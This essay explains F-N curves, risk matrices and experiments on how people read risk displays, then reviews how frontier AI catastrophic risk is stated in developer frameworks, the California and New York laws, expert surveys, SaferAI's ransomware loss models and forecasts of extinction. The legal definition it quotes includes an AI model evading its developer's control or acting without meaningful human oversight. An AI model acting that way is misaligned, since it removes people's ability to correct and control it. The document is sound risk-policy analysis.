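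Finally, the estimated frequency of disasters depends on when a list starts and ends. *Fatal train accidents on Britain's mainline railways* (Evans, 2000) used data up to 1997. The Ladbroke Grove crash, then by far the worst accident in Britain involving modern trains, happened before the paper appeared. On Evans's later list, accidents with 30 or more deaths happened 0.065 times a year from 1967 to 1997. The figure is 0.091 if the list ends in 1999, just after the crash, and 0.057 if it ends in 2019. The start date matters just as much, because the deadliest accident, with 49 deaths, happened in November 1967, the first year of the list. Researchers often begin a study because of a recent disaster, so their lists tend to end soon after one and overstate the frequency.

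### Records against calculated curves

A PRA can cover new technology and accidents that have never happened, but it includes only the accident sequences that analysts thought to list. Sornette and colleagues note that analysts often study one reactor at a time, ignore pools of used fuel, assume that the operators have a good safety culture, and drop sequences below a certain frequency. An assessment with these gaps would have missed much of what happened at Fukushima.

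They think that PRAs especially underestimate cascades, in which one failure causes another. A simplified version of their model shows how a cascade can produce a heavy tail. Suppose each failure has a 20% chance of causing another, and each additional failure multiplies the damage by ten. Events ten times larger are then five times rarer, so α is log 5 / log 10, or 0.7. If better barriers cut the chance of another failure to 10%, α rises to 1. An analyst who slightly underestimates this chance at each failure will therefore make the whole tail too thin. The model does not prove that nuclear accidents happen this way, since many other processes can produce the same exponent.

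The gap between the historical record and the calculated risk is smaller for core damage than for cost. At one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, the upper end of the usual PRA estimates, we would expect one or two such accidents worldwide by 2012, but there were three to five. Sornette and colleagues admit that these are too few to support strong conclusions. Many plants have much lower estimates, which would make three to five accidents more surprising.

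Calculated risks are sometimes higher than estimates based on past accidents. Britain's rail safety board has a model that combines accident data with expert judgement to estimate the risk from about 130 types of accident. Evans found that its estimates of deaths a year from collisions, derailments and overruns were 1.4 to 2.6 times his own. The model may overestimate the risk, or it may include disasters that Britain has been lucky to avoid. The two sets of estimates never differed by more than about 30% for collisions with road vehicles, which are more common and rarely kill more than a few people.

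An analyst with both kinds of evidence should plot both curves on the same graph. A regulator can rely on either curve where the two agree, as they do for level crossings. If they differ by a factor of 100, as they do for nuclear accidents costing over $1 billion, the regulator should check whether the curves cover the same plants and kinds of accident before choosing between them.

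## Do people understand these curves?

Plotting a recorded curve beside a calculated one only helps readers who can interpret both. Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing how well people understand F-N diagrams. The closest evidence comes from experiments on complementary cumulative curves, which work the same way, with the height at any value showing the probability of that value or more. F-N diagrams are probably harder to read, because they usually have logarithmic axes and cover much rarer events than the curves in those experiments.

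### Reading chances and averages

*Graphical Communication of Uncertain Quantities to Nontechnical People* (Ibrekk and Morgan, 1987) tested how well-educated people with little or no technical training read nine displays of an uncertain quantity. Participants were asked for the average, the chance of exceeding a given value and the chance of falling between two values. The best display depended on the question. A cumulative curve on its own severely misled some people about the average. A half-forgotten knowledge of statistics didn't help, and even people who knew the basics well made more mistakes than the researchers would have liked. Ibrekk and Morgan recommended printing the cumulative curve directly above a density plot and marking the average on both.

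The average is also hard to find on the curve of the imaginary plant with four accident types. The curve starts at 0.01111 fatal accidents a year and drops to a tenth of that after one death, so 90% of fatal accidents kill one person. But the average is 3.6 deaths per fatal accident (0.04 deaths a year divided by 0.01111 fatal accidents a year), and nothing on the graph marks it.

Edwards, Snyder and colleagues (2012), in *Decision Making for Risk Management*, compared ten displays across eight scenarios. Participants answered questions about each graph and then chose whether to act. They estimated probabilities most accurately from complementary cumulative curves, but estimated averages and made choices most accurately with error bars and box plots, which show a range around a central value. Their choices got worse under time pressure.

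These results suggest that an F-N curve works well for showing people how often to expect an accident with 100 or more deaths but poorly for showing which of two plants causes more deaths on average, so the analyst should also report each plant's average.

### Catching a bus 40 times

People may read a graph correctly and still make bad decisions with it, so Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) measured decisions in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*. They recruited 408 people online, gave each person one of ten displays of when a bus might arrive, and asked them 40 times when they would go to the stop. In one scenario, participants earned 8 coins for each minute at home watching television and 14 for each minute at brunch with friends, but lost 14 for each minute at the bus stop. After each choice they learned whether they had caught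 the bus, and the coins counted towards a cash bonus.

The best display was a stack of 50 dots, each representing a 2% chance. By the last trial, people who saw it made choices worth 97% of the best possible payoff on average. That was 5 percentage points above the average for people who saw only a single predicted arrival time, with a 95% interval of 2 to 8 points. The complementary cumulative curve did nearly as well as the dots and better than density plots and interval plots, which designers often consider simpler.

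Three groups saw a sentence giving the chance that the bus would arrive at a certain time or later. The sentence worked fairly well when the chance was 60% or 99%, but at 85% people did little better than with no information about uncertainty. Fernandes and colleagues think the problem is that one probability can't suit every decision. Someone going to an important meeting needs the 99% time, while someone going to a casual lunch can take a bigger risk.

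In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), people also made better decisions when an AI system's predictions came with information about their uncertainty. *DataRecycle* (2026) reports a test in which 12 people used two displays of uncertainty, density plots and bars based on complementary cumulative curves. They were more accurate with the bars on four of five tasks, including estimating the chance that a value exceeds a threshold. The researchers had designed the bars themselves and did not adjust their p-values for testing several tasks. Three of the four results would remain significant after a simple correction, but the fourth might not.

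The bus experiment is good evidence that ordinary people can learn to use a cumulative curve. But its participants had 40 chances to learn from their mistakes, on a scale of minutes, and they improved as they went. A regulator who allows an accident once in 10,000 years will almost certainly never find out whether the decision was right.

The dots would not transfer well either. *When(ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) found that dots made people's probability estimates more consistent than density plots did, cutting the variance by a factor of about 1.15. But in pilot tests for *From Delays to Densities* (2024), people were unfamiliar with dot plots and needed an explanation. More importantly, a plot with 50 dots can't represent anything rarer than 1 in 50. Showing an accident with a 1-in-10,000 chance as a single dot would take 10,000 dots.

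### Logarithmic axes and very small numbers

Even scientists can misread logarithmic axes. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of American ecologists in which 93% of respondents correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary scales, but only 56% did so when both scales were logarithmic. It also cites research on engineering students, who found negative exponents such as 10⁻⁴ especially difficult. These exponents often label the vertical axis of F-N diagrams. The students did better when the axis had unevenly spaced tick marks to remind them of the scale.

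Very low probabilities are another problem. People may fail to distinguish them, as in Prevaes's flood survey, and may also doubt them. *Presenting uncertainty in health risk assessment* (1995) reports that people seemed to find a risk of 1 in a million less credible than one of 1 in 1,000, though the researchers wanted others to confirm this.

Research on floods provides little evidence of whether people understand these curves. A British review, *Communication and dissemination of probabilistic flood warnings*, lists cumulative graphs among the ways of presenting weather and climate forecasts, but found few warnings that explicitly stated a probability. A companion report, *How the public and professional partners make sense of information about risk*, found very little research on communicating risk to professionals. Insurers use similar curves for financial losses, but there seems to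 be no published test of how well people read them.

Most of the experiments tested members of the public, but the main users of F-N diagrams are engineers and planners. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026), which studied forecasts for deciding whether to turn off an electricity grid, also tested the public and cautions against treating its results as a measure of expert performance. Engineers who draw F-N curves every week surely read them better than most people, but the survey of ecologists suggests that a scientific education alone isn't enough to read them well.

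### Four likely misreadings

Readers can easily make at least four mistakes with these diagrams. The examples use the imaginary plant and the British criterion extended to 0.01/N, which allows accidents that kill 100 or more people at a frequency of up to 0.0001 a year.

- Readers may take "N or more" to mean "exactly N". At 50 deaths the plant's curve is at 0.00011, which looks like one accident with 50 deaths every 9,000 years, but the plant has no accident of that size.
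- They may underestimate a small gap. If each factor of ten takes up 2 centimetres of the vertical axis, a plant whose curve is 6 millimetres higher has accidents twice as often.
- They may assume that equal gaps mean equal harm. Doubling a frequency of 0.01 adds 1,000 times as many accidents as doubling a frequency of 0.00001, but the gap on the graph is the same.
- They may look only at whether the curve crosses the limit. At 100 deaths, frequencies of 0.00011 and 0.0009 both fail and 0.00009 passes, although the first is much closer to the third than to the second.

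Better labels could reduce the first three mistakes. The last is harder to prevent, because drawing a limit line encourages people to read the graph as pass or fail. Even a reader who makes none of these mistakes sees only what the analyst chose to plot, and the WASH-1400 comparison left out cancer deaths.

### One probability or one word

A single probability is much easier to understand. Pannell Discussions' *433. Depicting risk in graphs for farmers* (2025), a blog post, suggests telling a farmer that spraying weeds now gives an 80% chance of raising the crop yield by at least 0.2 tonnes per hectare. According to the post, this leaves out the chance of any other gain. The words "at least" make the statement one point on a cumulative curve, like HSE's criterion of 50 deaths once in 5,000 years. The bus experiment suggests that whether such a statement helps can depend on which point is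 chosen.

A verbal label such as "unlikely" is even shorter, but people interpret it differently, and its meaning can change with the context. One resident might take an "unlikely" flood to mean a 1-in-10 chance, and another might take it to mean a 1-in-1,000 chance.

Labels that judge a number as well as describe it can also lead people to make choices that conflict with their own values. This happened to some participants in *Making sense of uncertainty* (2012) because the labels attracted so much attention. The labels "intolerable" and "broadly acceptable" on British F-N diagrams may have the same effect. A councillor who cares a lot about large accidents might see that the curve lies in the acceptable region and stop looking at its right-hand end.

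### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood bands on one axis and impact bands on the other. Britain's National Risk Register uses one in which each likelihood band is five times as high as the one below.

Sutherland and colleagues tested matrices on 2,699 people in two experiments about flood risk. In the first, people who saw a standard matrix answered 7.6 of 18 difficult comparison questions correctly, and people who read a short text answered 7.2, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right did slightly better, at 7.75.

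In the second experiment, the researchers labelled the bands either 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 5, 25, 125, 625, and told everyone that each level was five times greater than the last. The average score was 7.6 with the first set and 10.4 with the second. One group that saw the second set in a text with a separate key scored 10.9, almost as high as the best matrix group. The numbers therefore mattered more than the picture, which is a good reason to print full values instead of exponents on the axes of an F-N diagram.

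The other objection to matrices is that they can give a higher rating to a smaller risk, as the risk analyst Tony Cox proved in 2008. Suppose one column covers 10 to 99 deaths, the next covers 100 to 999, and one row covers frequencies from 0.0001 to 0.001 a year. An accident with 90 deaths and a frequency of 0.0009 causes 0.081 expected deaths a year. An accident with 110 deaths and a frequency of 0.0002 causes 0.022, but gets the higher rating because it falls in the next column. The order is still wrong if we square the deaths to reflect aversion to large accidents, since the first accident then scores three times as high as the second.

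*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which a matrix from an American military standard ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order. A matrix can also hide large differences. The accident with 90 deaths causes 81 times as many expected deaths as one that kills 10 people at a frequency of 0.0001, but both fall in the same cell.

Cox looked for a minimum standard that a matrix could still meet. This standard, which the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains under the name "weak consistency", requires every risk in a red cell to be greater than every risk in a green one. A red cell therefore can't share an edge with a green cell, because two risks on either side of the edge and close to it would be almost equal. Designers can put yellow cells between them, but such a matrix can still rank a yellow risk above a larger green one.

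The errors are worst when larger impacts are less likely. Suppose a two-by-two matrix has probability and loss each running from 0 to 1 and divided at 0.5. It rates a risk "medium" if either value is in the upper half and "low" if neither is. Across the three risks in the table, probability falls as loss rises.

| Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
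| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.090 | Medium |

The risk with the largest expected loss gets the lowest rating. Someone who gives large losses extra weight could defend putting the third risk above the second, but not the first. Eight to Late reports Cox's finding that, for risks like these, a random ranking would be better than the matrix's. Industrial accidents often follow this pattern, since small ones are common and disasters are rare. An F-N curve avoids these errors because it keeps the actual frequencies and deaths, although it can't rank two plants whose curves cross.

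### Choosing a format

Nobody has compared all these formats on the same decision, so the table is partly a judgement about how far the experiments apply.

| Reader and decision | Main format | Useful addition |
|---|---|---|
| Resident preparing for a flood | One or two probabilities, in numbers | The depth of water and the period covered |
| Councillors choosing between two sites | A short table of frequencies for 10, 100 and 1,000 or more deaths | Expected fatalities at each site |
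| Regulator reviewing a plant | An F-N curve with percentile curves | The average, printed on the graph |
| Engineer looking for the worst accident sequences | A scatter plot of separate sequences | The F-N curve for the whole plant |
| Committee sorting many rough estimates | A risk matrix with labels such as 1, 5, 25 | Actual figures for risks near a boundary |

Councillors need the short table because they have to think about large accidents but may see an F-N curve only once every few years. For the imaginary plant, the table could show that accidents with 10 or more deaths happen once in 900 years, those with 100 or more once in 9,000 years, and those with 1,000 or more once in 100,000 years. But people often misjudge which of two risks is greater when both are written as "1 in X" with different values of X, so Sutherland and colleagues switched to a fixed denominator in their second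 experiment. It would be safer to give the councillors the number of accidents expected in a million years, which is 1,110 for 10 or more deaths, 110 for 100 or more and 10 for 1,000 or more.

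## How is catastrophic risk from AI stated now?

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Companies, legislators and researchers worry that these systems could contribute to a disaster, for example by helping terrorists make a biological weapon. They describe this risk in several ways, most of which don't include a frequency.

| Form | Example | Frequency or probability? | Severity? |
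|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Training took more than 10²⁶ operations | No | No |
| Capability threshold | The model can explain how to make a lethal, contagious pathogen | No | Only implied |
| Verbal rating | The risk is "high" | In words, mixed with severity | In words, mixed with frequency |
| Legal definition | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Only as "foreseeable and material" | Yes |
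| Survey estimate | A 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm in five years | Yes | Yes, if the survey defines it |
| Risk threshold | At most a 1-in-10,000 chance a year of 1,000 or more deaths | Yes | Yes |

### Capability thresholds and ratings

In late 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frontier AI frameworks, which explain how a developer will manage the most severe risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how the six members of this industry body that had such frameworks (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) set their thresholds in mid-2025. A developer first names an ability that, without safeguards, could enable extreme harm. Meta's example was "PhD level proficiency in biology", in a scenario that leads to a biological weapon. If a model has the ability, the developer judges whether the safeguards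 are good enough to release the model or continue training it.

A developer can take both steps without estimating how likely the harm is. OpenAI, for instance, asked whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) concludes that capability thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible and often neglect outside factors, such as who might want to attack.

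Some developers also rate risk in words. Meta rated models "Moderate", "High" or "Critical" by their potential to enable a catastrophe in the planned form of release. The same word can cover very different risks. A developer might use "low" for both a 1-in-100 chance of 1,000 deaths, an average of 10 deaths, and a 1-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, an average of 8,000.

Many frameworks cover only marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. The Forum warns that this allows "risk creep". Suppose a framework lets each new model raise the yearly chance of an attack by up to 10%, compared with the models already available. Ten successive models that each raise it by 8% would all pass, but together they would more than double it. Farmer's line had a similar weakness, because ten accidents could each pass even when their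 total risk was too high. For its initial assessments, Anthropic avoided this problem by comparing models with a fixed 2023 baseline. However, the Forum points out that a fixed baseline can put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors are less strict.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California enacted SB 53, its law on frontier AI, in September 2025. AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), in an online archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model "will materially contribute to" one of two outcomes in a single incident:

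- more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or
- property losses above $1 billion, whether the property is damaged or gone.

The definition also requires the model to do at least one of three things. The first is giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that is already public in a similar form, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model didn't materially contribute.

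New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition, but adds that a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property damage. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that a late amendment brought the Act closer to California's law. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate.

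The number of people in the American definition is almost the same as in HSE's 2001 criterion for British industrial sites. HSE also gave a frequency, once in 5,000 years, so its criterion is a point on an F-N diagram. The American definition has no frequency, so it gives only a position on the diagram's horizontal axis.

The definition also does not distinguish 51 deaths from 5 million. Suppose one model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of contributing to 51 deaths, and another has the same chance of contributing to 5 million. Both pose a "catastrophic risk", although the expected fatalities are about 0.05 a year for the first and 5,000 a year for the second. Ten separate incidents that each kill 40 people fall outside the definition, even though they kill 400 people in total.

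This matters less than it would in a safety limit. Legislators wrote the definition to decide which risks developers must assess and report, and a single cut-off is easy to apply. Both states also require large developers to publish the thresholds they use, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds". A developer could therefore set stricter limits for larger disasters, but doesn't have to.

The cut-off of 50 people seems to have been a compromise or a guess. One California State Assembly committee analysis, apparently of an earlier draft, gives a cut-off of 100, and a later one gives 50. By 2027, and every year after, a state department must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but the law doesn't require it to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

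### Other meanings of "catastrophic"

Some other sources use "catastrophic" for much larger disasters. The Forum reports that Britain's National Risk Register uses it for more than 1,000 deaths. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths as an example. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's definition of "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It gave that developer only 10% for stating its risk tolerance as scenarios with probabilities, because the framework defined the harm but not the probability of it that the company would accept.

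Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, set the cut-off for catastrophe at more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion. They asked 272 experts to spread their probabilities over five levels of severity for each of 24 risks in the five years to late 2030. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds and could change their answers after seeing other people's reasons.

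On average, respondents gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from AI with dangerous capabilities if organisations and governments took no further measures. They put the chance at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. Even with practical safety measures, they put it above 5% for every risk. If the risks were independent, 24 chances of 5% would mean a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years. The risks overlap, so the combined figure would be lower, but still very high.

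The 21.5% covers more than the chance of a million deaths, because the top level also included large financial losses and civilisation-wide damage to democracy or privacy. Fukushima would count as catastrophic because of its estimated cost of $166 billion, although radiation killed nobody soon after the accident. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different harms in mind, and describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

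A survey about extinction avoids this ambiguity, since extinction means everyone dies. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament's estimate of roughly 3% for the chance of human extinction from AI this century. But an extinction estimate doesn't cover disasters that kill a thousand or a million people.

### The case for risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that developers and regulators should state the likelihood and severity of harm they will accept, because a capability is only a proxy for harm. A company that sets separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology may accept far more risk from one than from the other without noticing. If it measures both risks in deaths or dollars, it can hold them to the same standard. Setting the limit before estimating the risk also makes it harder for a company to decide that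 whatever it found is acceptable.

They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. The analyst traces how a capability could lead to harm, then finds the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the risk threshold.

Suppose a regulator says that no model may add more than 0.0001 a year to the frequency of biological attacks that kill 1,000 or more people. Analysts think that two groups a year attempt such an attack, and that each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of success without AI. The frequency without AI is therefore 0.0002 a year, and a model reaches the capability threshold if it raises each group's chance of success by 50%. If there were 20 groups instead of two, the threshold would be a 5% increase.

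Because such estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues say that risk thresholds should "inform, but not determine" decisions. A company that exceeds a threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, instead of stopping automatically. It could also keep a capability threshold that seems too lax given the risk estimate, if it had good reason to distrust the estimate or if the capability had large benefits.

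The NRC similarly uses its frequency-consequence target for advanced reactors to direct attention, not to pass or fail designs. But a reactor designer also faces a mandatory dose limit and a regulator who can refuse a licence. An AI company that enforces its own threshold can cite the benefits of its AI, or doubts about the risk estimate, to justify a decision it already wanted to make. Koessler and colleagues partly address this problem by arguing that regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) likewise contrasts arms-race reasoning about AI with the older view that risk thresholds should reflect public values.

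### Borrowing limits from aircraft and reactors

*Affirmative safety* (2024) presents nuclear regulation as a model for AI and cites two of the NRC's limits: the 0.1% objective for deaths from reactor accidents and the benchmark of 1 in 10,000 years for core damage. Neither restricts how many people one accident may kill.

Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing. The limit is hard to apply to AI, which has no obvious equivalent of a flight-hour. If it applied to each hour that a copy of a model runs, it would allow one catastrophe in about 114,000 years for a single copy running all year, and almost nine a year for a million copies.

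Besides choosing a unit, a regulator has to decide how many kinds of accident one limit covers. American rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, about the same as their sum. An AI company that applied the combined figure separately to biology, hacking and loss of control would allow three times as much total risk.

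Other industries do not agree on a limit either. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, Koessler and colleagues report annual upper limits of 1 in 10,000 for British transport of dangerous goods and 1 in a billion for Swiss tunnels and fixed installations. These limits differ by a factor of 100,000, so a limit for AI copied from another industry would depend on which industry was chosen.

### Are the estimates too unreliable?

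In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum calls capability thresholds an effective compromise for now. Aviation regulators can use accident data and well-understood failures, but AI developers have little history to draw on, and their systems may fail in new ways. Developers can test what a model can do much more easily than they can predict what people will do with it. In a later report, the Forum adds that aviation safety deals mostly with unintentional failures, while AI developers also have to worry about deliberate misuse.

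WASH-1400 supports this caution. Its analysts had failure data for pumps and valves, yet reviewers still found their error bands too narrow. Koessler and colleagues also worry that a numerical limit would reward companies for producing low estimates. One of their remedies is to ask separate assessors about each stage of a biological attack, from idea to release.

But setting a capability threshold doesn't remove the uncertainty. In the example above, a company could allow any model that raises an attacker's chance of success by less than half, without estimating how many attackers there are. Even if it never wrote down a number, it would be accepting up to 0.0001 extra attacks a year if there are two groups, or 0.001 if there are 20.

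In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five developers' frameworks from 2023 to 2025 and found that none stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards. They argue that developers assume any danger outside the framework is small enough to ignore. Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand the risk well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that developers should estimate a poorly understood risk with a wide range rather than leave it out.

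They also believe that disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligent AI with today's understanding, so they expect honest estimates to look alarming. Their argument about omitted risks doesn't depend on that belief. The Forum's objection is a good reason not to use an estimate as a strict pass-or-fail test, but a much weaker reason not to publish an estimate along with its uncertainty.

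Publishing more numbers could still go wrong. The undated post *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* collects safety limits from many industries to show how little risk they accept, but it says regulators shouldn't ask for "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments" and that caution matters more than perfectly calibrated estimates.

### Different limits for different severities

A single risk threshold is only one point. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators more often set several pairs of likelihood and severity for deaths, which an analyst can draw on an F-N diagram. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* gives an example from American aviation, where failures with minor effects, such as slightly more work for the crew, may have a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 per flight-hour. For hazardous failures the range is 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion, and catastrophic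 failures must be rarer still. These limits form a stepped criterion line, with words instead of numbers on the severity axis.

Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals from 2025, including one by Caputo and colleagues, to make AI capability thresholds more robust with quantitative risk tiers. If each tier had its own severity and maximum frequency, the tiers would effectively form a criterion line, much like Canada's dose bands. Raman and colleagues, also in 2025, proposed thresholds for harms such as deception, discrimination and economic damage. Ziosi and colleagues report that other researchers doubt how well such harms can be expressed in risk-management terms.

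The people who set the tiers would have to decide how quickly the permitted frequency should fall as the number of deaths rises. This choice is unusually important for AI because the possible disasters range so widely in size. If the line starts at HSE's point of 50 deaths once in 5,000 years, a slope of -1 allows 5 million deaths once in 500 million years. A slope of -2 allows them once in 50 trillion years, which is thousands of times the age of the universe.

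## Could a frequency-consequence curve be drawn for AI?

To apply a stepped limit to AI, a regulator would still need an estimate of how often AI will contribute to disasters of each size. Analysts have enough data to draw a rough curve for some kinds of cybercrime, but they have only a few forecasts for disasters that kill millions of people.

### Ransomware, step by step

In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published nine models of cyberattacks. The models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cover attacks from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain how to choose which attacks to model. Their lists of attackers, targets and methods give 560 combinations, and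 they keep mainly the ones that are common, realistic and likely to change with AI.

Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. One model concerns criminal groups of about ten people. They break into medium-sized companies through a flaw in public-facing software, steal and encrypt the data, and demand a ransom. Without AI, the estimated loss is

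10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

The analysts calculated the 6.4% chance of success by multiplying the chances of the separate steps, which included a 65% chance of moving through the company's network, a 90% chance of collecting the data and an 80% chance of encrypting it. They drew on industry surveys, government data and past cases, and a specialist reviewed each model.

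To estimate the effect of AI, they asked how each number would change if the attackers had unrestricted access to an AI system that could solve a particular hacking task from the Cybench or BountyBench benchmark. Nine specialists answered for the ransomware model, discussed their answers and answered again. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range.

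This took so much work that the researchers used a language model, playing five kinds of expert, for the other eight scenarios. They also used these simulated experts for the ransomware model. A computer then picked one expert at random, drew a value for each quantity from that expert's range, multiplied the values, and repeated the process 100,000 times. The table shows the ransomware results from the simulated experts.

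| AI available to the attackers | 5th percentile of yearly loss | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best in October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Able to solve all the benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

In the first row, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. The human specialists expected larger increases in risk than the simulated specialists did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

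In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of 2025 raised the estimated loss. The exceptions were state espionage and ransomware against large companies, where the average fell. Murray and colleagues attributed this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder the attackers. But these experts also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which had long upper tails. Cutting off an upper tail lowers the average, so part of the fall does not reflect any effect of AI.

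Wisakanto and colleagues propose a coarser method in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). An assessor samples possible hazards, traces how each could lead to harm, and records the reasoning in a workbook. According to Murray and colleagues, the assessor then places each scenario in a band of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and a band of likelihood. To get the likelihood, the assessor multiplies the chance that a capability exists by the chance that somebody misuses it and the chance that the misuse causes harm. If these are 50%, 10% and 1%, the likelihood is 1 in 2,000.

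Wisakanto and colleagues combine the two bands into one of ten risk levels. An analyst could instead add up the likelihoods, starting from the most severe band, to get a crude, stepped F-N curve. Each band covers a wide range, so a step could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### From an average to a curve

SaferAI's percentiles show how uncertain the experts are about the average yearly loss, not how much losses vary between attacks or years, so they don't form a frequency-consequence curve. Each run of the simulation produces only an average, and an average of $102 million a year could come from 128 ordinary attacks a year or from one $1 billion attack about every ten years.

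To draw a curve, the analyst would have to add a second loop that simulates many separate years for each set of values. Murray and colleagues left this out to keep the method simple, but list it as a possible extension. They also warn that their estimates probably understate the total risk where losses have heavy tails, and recommend modelling the tails separately.

*Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) outlines the missing step for ordinary cyberattacks on a single organisation. The analyst starts with the frequency of incidents and draws the cost of each one from a lognormal distribution fitted to published losses in the same industry. Simulating many incidents gives a loss exceedance curve, which is a frequency-consequence curve with consequences measured in money. The paper acknowledges that the lognormal understates extreme losses.

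The next table shows how much the choice of distribution matters for SaferAI's 128 successful attacks a year. Both columns assume an average cost of $0.8 million per attack. The lognormal has a median of $0.4 million, and the power law has a tail exponent of 1.5.

| Cost of one attack | Frequency with a lognormal | Frequency with a power law |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million or more | Once in 2.5 years | Once in 1.8 years |
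| $100 million or more | Once in 5,700 years | Once in 57 years |

The two curves are close at $10 million but differ by a factor of 100 at $100 million. The companies in this scenario have revenues of $10 million to $50 million, so only an attack that spread to many of them could cost $100 million. Records of ordinary ransomware are little help in estimating how often that would happen.

Insurers also have little data on storms and earthquakes. *From Manual Construction to AI-Driven Scenario Emergence* (2026) describes how their models turn a few hundred historical events into tens of thousands of synthetic ones, then draw an exceedance curve from those. There is no comparable record of AI disasters from which to generate synthetic events. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier trial of the benchmark method, points out that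 some AI risks, such as losing control of a system, have no precedent.

### Two points from a forecasting tournament

Forecasters can still estimate the chance of events that have never happened. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, and the chance that it would cause human extinction by then. The first two rows of the table give the median forecasts usually quoted. The other rows are calculated from those figures, assuming a world population of 8 billion.

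| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of more than 800 million deaths | 2.13% | 12% |
| Chance of extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Slope between the two points | -0.75 | -0.60 |
| Expected deaths from extinction alone | 30 million | 240 million |
| Expected deaths from all disasters above 800 million | 70 million | 460 million |

The two outcomes are a factor of ten apart in deaths, so the superforecasters' slope is

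log(0.0038 / 0.0213) / log(10) = -0.75.

Both slopes are shallower than -1, so the largest disasters dominate the average, as they do for the costs of nuclear accidents. If the line is straight between the two points, as the last row of the table assumes, extinction accounts for 43% of the expected deaths in the superforecasters' forecasts and 52% in the experts'.

A straight line fits any two points, so these forecasts can't show the real shape of the curve. If we extend the lines toward smaller disasters, the superforecasters' line reaches a 100% chance at about 5 million deaths and the experts' line at about 24 million. Hardly anyone thinks a disaster of that size is certain, so the curve must be flatter for smaller disasters. The medians also come from separate questions, so the slope between them may not match any one person's view.

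Newer forecasts cover some of the middle range of severity. The 2026 survey by Saeri and colleagues covered several levels of severity, so its results could be drawn as a curve for each risk. But it covered only the next five years and didn't measure severity by deaths alone, so those curves shouldn't be plotted on the same graph as the tournament's. It would be better to ask one group of people for the chances of at least 1,000, 1 million, 100 million and 8 billion deaths over the same period.

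### What one probability of doom leaves out

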